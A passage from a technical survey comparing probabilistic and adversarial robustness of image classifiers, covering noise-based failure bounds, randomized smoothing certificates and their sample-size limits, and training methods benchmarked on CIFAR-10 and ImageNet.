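| 2.4% | 1% |
| 5% | 8 in 10 million |
| 10% | about 3.5 × 10⁻²² |
| 50% | below 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ |
| More than 100% | 0 |

Only the case in the last row is adversarially robust, and no feasible number of random samples can distinguish it from the case in the row above. A certificate that p is below 1% implies only that an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 2.4% of the radius, and this holds only because the classifier is linear with equal weights.

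The example requires high dimension. With d equal weights and an attacker who needs half the radius, Hoeffding's bound on p is e^(−d/8). For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, that is 54%, which hardly limits p. The weights also have to be spread out. If a single pixel carried all the weight and the attacker still needed half the radius, the classifier would fail on 25% of uniform samples.

### The square root of the dimension

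Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived a clear separation between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations for simple classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this result to classifiers with curved boundaries. They compare the L2 distance r from the original input to the nearest adversarial example with the L2 distance one has to travel from that input in a random direction before the label changes.

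For a linear classifier, the ratio follows from simple geometry. In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, and only about 1/√d of a random step leads towards the boundary. A random perturbation therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one. The factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 390 for ImageNet images of 224×224 pixels. (A single random direction can need a much longer or somewhat shorter step, depending on its angle to the boundary.)

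A neural network's boundary is curved, and a random step that long could meet it much earlier or later. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side and taking the inverse of the radius of the smallest ball they need anywhere along it. They prove that the √d rule still holds, up to constant factors, if the curvature of the boundary between the original class and each nearby class is small enough compared with 1/r.

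They also considered an attacker who searches for the shortest adversarial perturbation among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. This perturbation is √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall, compared with √d for random noise. If m is 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only ten. On ImageNet, searching just ten random directions reduces it from about 390 to about 120. A small amount of searching therefore removes much of the protection that high dimension gives against noise.

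In tests on four trained networks, with 1,000 images each, the average ratio was within 10% of √(d/m) for every m from d down to d/100. These tests did not include purely random noise, for which m is 1. The curvature that Fawzi and colleagues estimated from two-dimensional slices also met the theorem's condition only for larger subspaces, such as those with m = d/1000.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, tested the purely random case. They increased the radius of the noise until it changed the label in 1.5% of draws, then compared this radius with the distance to the nearest adversarial example in the same norm. For uniform L∞ noise and a linear classifier, they proved that the ratio is of the order of

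Σ |wᵢ| / √(Σ wᵢ²).

This equals √d for equal weights, about 0.8√d for weights in a random direction, and 1 if only one weight is nonzero. For a network with a nearly flat boundary, the gradient at the nearest boundary point replaces the weights. On 200 ImageNet images, the noise radius for VGG-19 was close to the value predicted from its adversarial distance.

They also used the formula to predict how coarsely one can round an image's colours before its label changes. Most ImageNet images kept their label even after heavy rounding, for example to 3 bits. So a network can tolerate visible damage to an image and still have an adversarial example that a viewer can't tell from the original.

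### How close the failures have to be

A low p guarantees no minimum distance to the nearest failure, but any p above zero sets a maximum on a related distance. In Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, this maximum comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose one adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and a share p of the noisy copies get the wrong label. Then the share of noisy copies that lie within an L2 distance r of a wrongly labelled point is at least

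Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

The ordinary isoperimetric inequality concerns shapes in the plane: among all shapes with the same area, a circle has the shortest perimeter, so it gains the least area when every edge moves outwards by a small amount. Under a Gaussian distribution, the shape that gains least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The set of failures gains at least as much as a half-space with the same probability, whatever the network looks like. Setting the share to one half gives the bound for a typical noisy copy when p is below one half:

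median distance to the nearest failure ≤ σΦ⁻¹(1 − p).

With σ = 0.1 and p = 1%, the bound on the median distance is 0.23. With p at one in a million, it is 0.48, so making failures 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the bound. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a 224×224 colour image by about 39, roughly 80 times as far as 0.48. The median distance can reach 1.0 only if p is below about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

Trained networks fall far short of this. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and tested it with noise of σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images still had a failure rate of one in a thousand or more. For each of these images, at least half the noisy copies are within a distance of 0.31 from a failure.

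The bound relies on some noisy copies failing. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups it with results that attribute adversarial examples to ordinary errors. The paper also describes a different result that holds even for classifiers with no errors on clean data, where the adversarial examples follow from the geometry of the classes alone.

### From the noisy image to the clean one

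The isoperimetric bound applies to noisy copies of an image, and the original image may be much further from any failure. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images might fail whenever the noise added to an image has an L2 length above 5.71. With σ = 0.1, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to 5.54, and about 1% are longer than 5.71. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from a failure, consistent with the bound of 0.23, but the original image is 5.71 from the nearest failure.

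Such cases cannot occur if the boundary near the image is flat, so that the failures fill a half-space. The distance from the clean image to the nearest failure is then exactly σΦ⁻¹(1 − p). This is a strong assumption, because it has to hold over the whole region that the noise reaches.

Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies failed and multiplied it by 2.33 to predict the distance to the nearest failure. They then compared this with the distance to the closest failure that a PGD attack could find. The two distances were close for most images. The largest deviations came from a network trained against adversarial examples, whose failures were further away than predicted. PGD may miss the nearest failure, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

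For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. At that rate, the flat-boundary formula predicts a poodle failure at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found a failure at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The 0.1% counted only copies labelled "miniature poodle", so a tester who measures only one kind of failure can easily overlook a closer failure of another kind.

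On MNIST, the flat-boundary assumption failed in the other direction. A network trained against small L∞ perturbations seemed to have learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but not noise large enough to carry a pixel across the threshold. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network, although it was much more robust to small perturbations. A high failure rate in large noise is therefore a poor guide to adversarial distance when a network thresholds its input in this way.

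### An attacker limited to random tries

The argument from rarity to safety does work against one kind of attacker. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, describe a "lazy adversary" who draws a perturbation at random instead of searching for the worst one. If the draw comes from the tester's distribution, it succeeds with probability p. An attacker who makes k independent draws and needs one success has a chance of

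1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which is at most kp. If p is one in a million, a thousand tries succeed with a probability of about 0.1%, and it takes about 693,000 tries to reach 50%. If p is 1%, the attacker gets there after 69 tries and reaches 99% after 459.

Protecting against even this attacker takes more samples than the usual certificates use. Drawing 688 samples without a failure certifies that p is below 1% at 99.9% confidence. But if p is only just below 1%, an attacker who also makes 688 tries will succeed with a probability of almost 99.9%. To give an attacker with 1,000 tries at most a 1% chance of success, p must be at most about one in 100,000. Certifying that at the same confidence takes about 690,000 samples without a failure, or nearly 700 for each of the attacker's tries.

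The formula also assumes that the attacker draws perturbations from the tester's distribution. Wang and colleagues measured average failure probabilities of 2.79% for uniform noise and 23.71% for noise trained to cause mistakes. For an image with these probabilities, at least one of ten tries would succeed 25% of the time with uniform noise and 93% of the time with trained noise. The attacker may also choose the image. A network with an average p of 0.5% may have one image in a hundred for which half of all perturbations cause a failure. An attacker who chooses such an image will almost always succeed within seven tries.

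An attacker with a limited number of queries can still search instead of guessing at random, using each class score to decide which way to move next, as in the 3,073-run attack on the linear classifier. Multi-level splitting uses the same information to find failures that plain sampling would miss. The formula for random tries applies only if the attacker ignores the results of earlier tries or gets no useful information from them, as when someone keeps resubmitting a photograph with fresh noise until it passes.

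### Between the average and the worst case

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, study the range between the two standards. They count an input as a failure if the network mislabels more than a share θ of its perturbations, and train networks to keep such inputs rare. At θ = 0, the network has to withstand every perturbation, except possibly a set of probability zero. In high dimensions, the requirement is far easier to satisfy at a very small positive θ than at zero.

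The proof covers two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions around different means, with uniform noise in an L2 ball and a linear classifier. For any fixed θ between 0 and one half, the extra error from requiring robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but at θ = 0 it does not shrink.

Their formula gives the following for 3,072 dimensions, equally common classes, a radius of 1, class means two units either side of the boundary and a standard deviation of 1:

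| Requirement | Share of inputs that fail it |
|---|---|
| Correct label without noise | 2.3% |
| At most 1% of perturbations fail | 2.5% |
| At most one perturbation in a million fails | 2.8% |
| No perturbation fails | 15.9% |

An input meets the 1% requirement if it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least 0.042 away from it. For a one-in-a-million requirement, the minimum distance is 0.086, while protection against an attacker requires the full distance of 1. Probabilistic robustness is therefore easier to achieve, which Robey and colleagues present as an advantage. For random noise it is one, but the requirement is easier to meet because it leaves out the rare perturbations that an attacker would look for.

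In their CIFAR-10 experiments with an L∞ radius of 8/255, the network trained by their method met the 1% requirement on 88.55% of test images, more than with any of the nine other methods they compared. But its accuracy under a PGD attack with the same radius was only 0.71%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the theory and still describes the aim as robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

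Allowing a small share of failures can make learning easier, but not always. Robey and colleagues constructed a family of classifiers for which the worst-case standard takes many more training examples than the probabilistic one. For every θ below 1, Raman and colleagues constructed a family for which no learning method restricted to choosing a classifier from that family can reliably meet the probabilistic standard. The family has a VC dimension of at most 1, so it is easy to learn without noise, and the noise in their construction is uniform in a ball. However many examples the method sees, there is some distribution of inputs on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of choosing a classifier that fails the standard on more than an eighth of inputs, although a perfect classifier is available.

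The sharp cut-off at θ is part of the difficulty. Raman and colleagues showed that if the penalty rises gradually with p, ordinary training on examples works for every family with a finite VC dimension. This makes gradual penalties attractive for training, but a network that minimises one still has no guarantee against an attacker.

### In defence of the failure probability

For a system without an attacker, p is often the better measure. If the linear classifier above faced only uniform sensor noise, it would never fail in practice, yet a verifier would correctly report that it is not robust. Webb and colleagues note that the distance to the nearest counterexample "conveys little information about the prevalence of adversarial examples". They recommend their method for failures that arise by chance and not for cases with an effective adversary, so they did not propose using a low p to infer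 that a classifier is safe from attack.

Zhao links adversarial robustness to the security of the whole system and probabilistic robustness to its safety. This distinction is reasonable when an engineer knows that nobody will tamper with the inputs. It is less helpful for a road-sign classifier, which must handle adversarial stickers as well as rain, and whose failures are dangerous whatever the cause.

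Baluta and colleagues argue that the failure probability is useful for security too. They acknowledge the objection that an attacker would seek out the inputs on which the network fails, however rare they are. They answer partly by pointing to randomized smoothing, which gives a worst-case guarantee for the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, but not for the original network. They also argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is very hard to measure. Attacks give only upper bounds, which fall whenever someone invents a better attack, and verifiers cannot handle large networks.

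They propose a substitute called adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which PROVERO still answers "Yes" for a suitably low threshold. In their experiments it correlated strongly with the distances that attacks found, but they caution that it is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The ratio between the two depends on the classifier. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the test has no sampling error. For the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, the hardness is about 41 times the true L∞ distance. For a classifier that uses only one pixel, it is 1.02 times the distance. Two classifiers with the same hardness could therefore differ by a factor of about 40 in the distance to their nearest adversarial examples.

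Noise tests can still expose a weak defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, on images with Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences made gradients useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. None of the defences improved accuracy on the noisy images, so a simple noise test would have given their inventors an early warning. However, the linear classifier would have passed the same test despite having an adversarial example at half the allowed radius.

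## Randomized smoothing: from noise probabilities to a worst-case guarantee

Random samples can support a guarantee against every perturbation up to some radius, but the guarantee applies to a different classifier from the one that labelled the samples. Randomized smoothing builds this second classifier by letting an ordinary network, the base classifier f, vote on many noisy copies of the input. If n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value, the smoothed classifier is

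g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + n) = c).

Let p_A be the probability of the winning class. If f gives the clean image that same label, p_A is 1 − p, the base network's probabilistic robustness under this noise. Randomized smoothing first appeared as PixelDP, one of the networks on which Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO. Its developers used differential privacy to prove a radius within which the prediction cannot change, but that radius was always smaller than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest L2 radius that the class probabilities alone can guarantee.

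### The worst case is a flat boundary

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation v of L2 length r. The vote now depends on how f labels a cloud of noisy images centred on x + v, whereas the tester has sampled only the cloud centred on x. The two clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose the most votes:

1. The points that f labels A have probability p_A under the original cloud. The worst classifier is the one whose A-region loses the most probability when the cloud moves by v.
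2. At a point x + z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is exp(v·z/σ² − r²/(2σ²)). This ratio depends only on how far z extends in the direction of v, and it increases with that distance.
3. The worst A-region therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.)
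4. For this half-space to have probability p_A under the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x.
5. When the cloud moves a distance r towards the boundary, the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

Class A keeps more than half the votes as long as r is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If 99% of noisy copies of a cat photograph get the label "cat" at σ = 0.5, then R is 1.16. At a distance of 0.5, at least 91% of the votes are for "cat", whichever direction the attacker chooses. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it covers a network of any size. No larger radius can be guaranteed without further information about f, because the half-space classifier has the same p_A and its majority vote changes just beyond R.

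The formula also works for the linear classifier from the previous section, which noise never caused to misclassify, although an attacker needed only half the allowed radius. For a linear base classifier, the vote always agrees with f, and R is the exact L2 distance to the boundary. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.58ε, the boundary is 48 standard deviations away and p is about 10⁻⁵⁰². The formula then gives R ≈ 48 × 0.58ε ≈ 27.7ε, which is the L2 length of the attack that shifts every value by ε/2.

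If the tester also has an upper bound p_B on the probability of each other class, the radius becomes R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]. For p_A = 45% and p_B = 10%, R is 0.58σ, whereas the simpler formula gives no guarantee because p_A is below 50%.

### How the number of samples caps the radius

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A from samples. They guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies, draw 100,000 fresh ones, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's probability at an error level δ of 0.001. If the bound is above one half, they use it in place of p_A in the formula for R.

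Even if all n samples get the same label, the lower bound is only δ^(1/n). This limits the radius, as shown here for δ = 0.001.

| Samples, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 688 | 0.99 | 2.33σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1 million | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |
| 24 million | 0.9999997 | 5.00σ |

A classifier that outputs "cat" for every input is robust at any distance, but 100,000 samples certify it only up to 3.81σ. The zero-failure rule requires 688 samples without a failure to show that p is below 1%, and those same samples certify the vote up to 2.33σ. Using 145 times as many samples extends that radius by less than two thirds. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million reduces the maximum radius at 100,000 samples only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

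This ceiling is why published curves of certified accuracy against radius fall suddenly to zero. The summary table of Cohen and colleagues gives 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5. This looks like a misprint, because 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.91 at that noise level.

More noise raises the limit on the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. A radius of 7σ corresponds to a p of about 10⁻¹², and multi-level splitting was designed to estimate even smaller probabilities, so it might offer a way past the limit. Cohen and colleagues considered Webb and colleagues' version but did not use it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

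### Abstention

If the lower bound on p_A is one half or less, the certification procedure abstains. The classifier can also abstain during ordinary prediction, which uses far fewer votes. It compares the counts of the two leading classes and answers only if a fair coin would be very unlikely to produce such a lead. With 100 votes split between two classes and δ = 0.001, the leading class must have at least 67. At this δ, the probability of returning a class other than g(x) is at most 0.1%.

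On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common, because just inside the certified radius the correct class may have barely more than half the votes, and confirming such a narrow lead would take an impractical number of votes. The certificate guarantees that the majority class stays the same within the radius, but the classifier may still abstain.

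A system that has to keep answering could use a smaller radius. Within σ[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − 0.67], the top class keeps at least 75% of the votes, and a vote of 100 would abstain only about 3% of the time. (The noise also has to be fresh for each query. An attacker who knew it in advance could aim at those particular 100 copies.)

### The vote and the base network

The certificate covers only the vote, not the base network f. Suppose f mislabels a tiny pocket of images 0.01 away from the cat photograph. Very few noisy copies land in the pocket, so p_A and the certified radius barely change, but an attacker can still fool f with a change of 0.01. If a manufacturer certifies the vote but ships the base network to save computation, the guarantee does not apply to the shipped product.

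Baluta and colleagues use two classifiers to show that the better base network may be the one with the nearer adversarial example. In their drawing, the first network has no failures close to the input but mislabels most of the surrounding region, so its vote is wrong. The second has a failure nearby but labels most of the region correctly, so its vote is right.

The contrast is extreme in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.1 nearly always has an L2 length close to 5.54. If the first network fails on every perturbation longer than 5 and on no shorter ones, it misclassifies almost every noisy copy, so the vote is wrong. If the second network has a flat boundary at a distance of 0.2, it misclassifies only 2.3% of the copies, so the vote is correct and can be certified almost up to 0.2. Without voting, the first network is more robust, because its nearest adversarial example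 is 5 away rather than 0.2.

This is a good reason to measure p in security work. Someone choosing a base network for smoothing should compare failure probabilities under the smoothing noise, as Baluta and colleagues recommend, and can ignore the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### Better estimates of p_A

The 100,000 samples are a convention, and most images need far fewer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) distinguishes between finding the largest radius one can certify from a given sample and deciding whether an image is robust at a radius chosen beforehand.

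He shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is looser than necessary when p_A is near 1, which limits the largest certifiable radius. The interval always contains every value of p_A above δ^(1/n), so for those values its true confidence is 100% rather than 99.9%. To tighten the bound, he draws a random number W uniformly between 0 and 1. If all n samples agree, the lower bound becomes (δ/W)^(1/n) whenever W is above δ. The resulting interval has exactly the stated confidence, and he proves that no other valid interval is tighter. With 100,000 samples that all agree, however, the largest certifiable radius rises only from 3.81σ to a median of 3.84σ. Because W is random, two testers with identical counts will also report different radii.

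Confidence sequences save far more samples when the radius r is fixed in advance, because the tester then only has to decide whether p_A is above Φ(r/σ). One of Voráček's sequences recomputes an exact interval each time the sample has grown by a set factor. The other is built by betting on each label, with stakes based on the share of votes so far.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting method needed an average of 531 samples per image at a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 at a radius of 2. An earlier adaptive method with four planned looks at the data needed 1,976 and 4,623. The savings depend heavily on how many images lie close to the threshold. On a retrained network, for example, betting needed 2,206 samples at a radius of 0.5, about four times as many as before.

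The procedure must also estimate the right probability, since more samples cannot correct for estimating the wrong one. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports such an error in the image version of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards low-confidence predictions before the vote. The method's released code estimates the top class's share of the remaining votes and treats this as p_A. Suppose the method keeps 60% of noisy copies and labels 99% of those "cat". The code would certify a radius of 2.33σ. But the half-space argument applies to the share of all copies that are both kept and labeled "cat", which is 59.4%. With at most 0.6% for any other class, the two-class formula gives a radius of only 1.37σ.

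### Why L∞ guarantees shrink with dimension

Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 radius. The simplest way to get an L∞ radius is to divide by √d, because changing all d input values by ε produces a change of L2 length ε√d. For a 224×224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an L∞ radius of 8/255, a common benchmark, requires an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that much noise would obscure most of the image.

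Other noise distributions cannot do much better than the Gaussian radius divided by √d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise that guarantees a fixed L∞ radius for every base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to d in nearly every input value.

Uniform noise, the usual choice for estimating p, is even worse for certification. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that uniform noise between −b and b certifies an L∞ radius of less than 2b/d, even if the base network classifies every noisy copy correctly. Shifting the box of noisy images slightly in every coordinate leaves almost no overlap with the original box, and the network could output anything outside the original box. For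 CIFAR-10 with b = 0.5, the limit is less than a tenth of one brightness level.

These results apply to methods that have to work for every base classifier, so a method that uses the structure of real networks might still do better. The loss is also smaller when the extra pixels only enlarge the same picture, because higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging 4×4 blocks of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d.

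### Certified accuracy and its cost in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the vote is both correct and certified at a given radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the average certified radius is a less reliable measure, and prove that a trivial classifier can make it arbitrarily large. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier that always predicts "cat" is right on a tenth of the images and gets the maximum radius on each of them. With 100,000 samples, its average certified radius is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases.

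Many recent methods remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying. This is accurate but slow, and one such method took 52 minutes for a single ImageNet image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) trains a single network, rRCM, to denoise and classify in one run. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image. That choice needs its own certificate, so the method splits δ between the two votes and reports the smaller of the two radii.

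The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three L2 radii, with δ = 0.001. The times come from different graphics processors.

| Method | Samples | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, 2019 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 110 s |
| rRCM, smaller network | 10,000 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| rRCM, smaller network | 100,000 | 63.0% | 45.6% | 28.0% | 53 s |
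| rRCM, deeper network | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 101 s |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% | Not given |
| Dual smoothing | 10,000 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | Not given |

For the smaller rRCM network, ten times as many samples added at most one percentage point at these radii, so better networks account for nearly all of the progress since 2019. The zero in the fifth row is due to the sampling ceiling, because 10,000 samples at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.60. Dual smoothing avoids that zero, but on ImageNet it did worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at both smaller radii. A fixed σ of 1 also avoids the zero, reaching 24% at a radius of 2. The advantage of dual smoothing is over earlier methods that adapt σ to the image. On CIFAR-10, choosing σ raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

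Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because most papers certify only about 500 ImageNet images. An accuracy near 50% then has a 95% margin of error of more than four points. The samples are small because certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours at the original 110 seconds per image.

Deterministic methods avoid repeated runs by building networks whose class scores provably cannot change faster than a set rate. One run then gives both the label and the radius, with no failure probability δ. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to more than a billion parameters. At an L2 radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list its certified accuracy on ImageNet as 41.2%, compared with 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet-50 with 2,000 runs per image. The networks differ, so the 15-point gap is only a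 rough measure of how much the extra runs improve certified accuracy.

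## Whether the two kinds of robustness occur together in trained networks

A network can withstand almost all random noise and still have an adversarial example nearby, as the linear classifier with equal weights does. Researchers have tested whether this is rare in trained networks by comparing the images that a single network classifies, and by comparing networks trained with different methods. The two kinds of robustness appear closely linked across the images of a single network, but comparisons between networks sometimes show no link.

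### Fragile and sturdy images

Baluta and colleagues compared images within each of 38 networks, 33 for MNIST and five for ImageNet. For 25 images per network, they searched for the adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which PROVERO returns "Yes". They set θ and η to 0.001 and δ to 0.01, so a "Yes" rules out only failure probabilities above 0.2%. They then attacked the images with full access to the weights and correlated the hardness with the smallest perturbation that each attack found.

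One attack was PGD, which follows the gradients in small steps within a given L∞ radius. They ran it at 30 radii and kept the smallest at which it succeeded. The other attack, C&W (after Carlini and Wagner), minimises the L2 length of the perturbation plus a penalty that disappears once the label changes, and has no fixed radius.

The correlation averaged 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.99 across individual networks, and the five ImageNet networks averaged only 0.72 for PGD and 0.65 for C&W. Baluta and colleagues report that every correlation is significant at the 1% level, but that cannot be right for the lowest one. With 25 images, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.39 about 6% of the time.

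Within a network, images that tolerate more noise also tend to require a larger attack, probably because some images are further from the decision boundary in most directions. A tester who can only run the network could use noise tolerance to pick out the most fragile images for closer study.

Baluta and colleagues also suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. Their correlations do not test this, because a correlation ignores scale. The linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights and the one that uses a single pixel would each have a correlation of 1, although at equal hardness their adversarial distances differ by a factor of about 40. A better test would be to correlate average hardness with average attack distance across the 38 networks, but they do not report this correlation.

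A correlation also cannot certify that no attack exists, because it describes a trend and an attacker needs only one image that departs from it. The correlations cover only cases in which the attack succeeded, so they exclude images without a known adversarial example, which are the images a certificate would be for.

### How the training methods differ

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks trained with 13 methods on seven datasets. The methods differ mainly in which versions of a training image the network learns from. Nearly all reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the true class's softmax score. A score of 81% gives a loss of 0.21, and a score of 10% gives 2.3.

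Standard training minimises the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each image, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed version. The aim is to minimise the highest loss within the radius around each image.

Random-noise training minimises the average loss over random perturbations instead. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the total statistical robustness metric, found that one random perturbation per image in each pass is enough, so the method takes no more computation than standard training. They also argue that it generalises better to new images than adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 67.3% of training images but only 40.1% of test images. Their noise-trained network correctly labelled 98.1% of noisy training images and 92.4% of noisy test images.

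Robey and colleagues, whose probabilistic standard tolerates a share θ of failures, train on the tail of the losses. They use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. With θ = 5%, it is the average loss over the 5% of perturbations with the highest losses. An equivalent formula is easier to optimise:

CVaR(L) = min over a of [a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / θ],

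where L is the loss under a random perturbation. At θ = 100% this is the objective of random-noise training, and as θ approaches zero it approaches that of adversarial training.

If the average loss over the worst share θ of perturbations (the CVaR) is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then the failure probability p is below θ. When a perturbation makes the network mislabel the image, the true class has a softmax score of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2. If a share θ of perturbations caused errors, the CVaR would therefore be at least ln 2. Training, however, estimates the CVaR from only 20 random perturbations per image. For any θ below 5%, the estimate is the highest of the 20 losses, so targets of 1% and one in a million give the same training signal.

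AT-PR (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*) keeps the attack but changes which adversarial example the network learns from. It runs PGD from several random points to find different adversarial examples, estimates the width of the failing region around each, and trains on the one in the widest region. Correcting a wide region should lower p more than correcting the worst adversarial example, which may lie in a region so narrow that random noise almost never hits it.

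*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, draws adversarial examples at random. Its sampler starts from pure noise and takes 100 steps towards images that are close to the original but have a high loss. The method then gives slightly less weight to examples with a very high loss. It justifies this approach with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that amounts to Markov's inequality. Every failure has a loss of at least ln 2, so the failure probability p is at most the average loss under noise divided by ln 2, and random-noise training already minimises that average.

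The method weights each example in proportion to exp(−βL), where L is the example's loss, and β determines how close the method comes to random-noise training. With β = 0.42, the value that matches the sampler's settings, and many samples per image, the weights cancel the sampler's bias toward high-loss examples, and the method becomes training on Gaussian noise. With β = 0, it is adversarial training with an unusual attack. The experiments used β = 0.001, which makes the method almost entirely adversarial training, because even a loss of 10 reduces an example's weight by only 1%.

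### Adversarial training improves both

PRBench trained its CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 8/255, about 0.03. It tested them with noise at that radius and at larger ones, up to 0.12, and with several attacks at 8/255. The table gives results for ResNet-18 only. The failure rates are for uniform noise, averaged over the test images that each network labels correctly without noise. The attack column gives the share of all test images that each network labels correctly under AutoAttack.

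| Training | Clean accuracy | Failures, noise 0.03 | Failures, noise 0.12 | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 2.36% | 52.93% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.88% | 29.52% | 0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 1.33% | 31.73% | 0% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 0.32% | 4.54% | 44.01% | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 0.37% | 5.15% | 46.34% | 30 |

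Adversarial training reduced failures under noise by more than noise training did, although it did not target them, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 percentage points. Noise training more than halved the failures at the smaller radius but did not improve robustness to attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also produces probabilistic robustness, whereas training for probabilistic robustness does not generally produce adversarial robustness.

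This one-sided result makes sense. If an image has no adversarial example within the radius, no noise confined to that radius can change its predicted label. But noise training almost never presents the network with the rare directions that an attacker looks for. This argument applies only within the training radius, so the low failure rate at 0.12 is an empirical finding, and it doesn't hold for every network. For example, Ford and colleagues' MNIST network, trained against small L∞ perturbations, was much less accurate under heavy Gaussian noise than an ordinary network.

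Weak attacks can make a network seem more robust than it is. The CVaR network's accuracy was 41.79% under PGD with ten steps and 33.45% with 20, which looks like substantial adversarial robustness, but its accuracy under C&W was zero. The CVaR network also took twice as long to train as the adversarially trained network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the CVaR algorithm as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but that depends on the number of random samples and attack steps.

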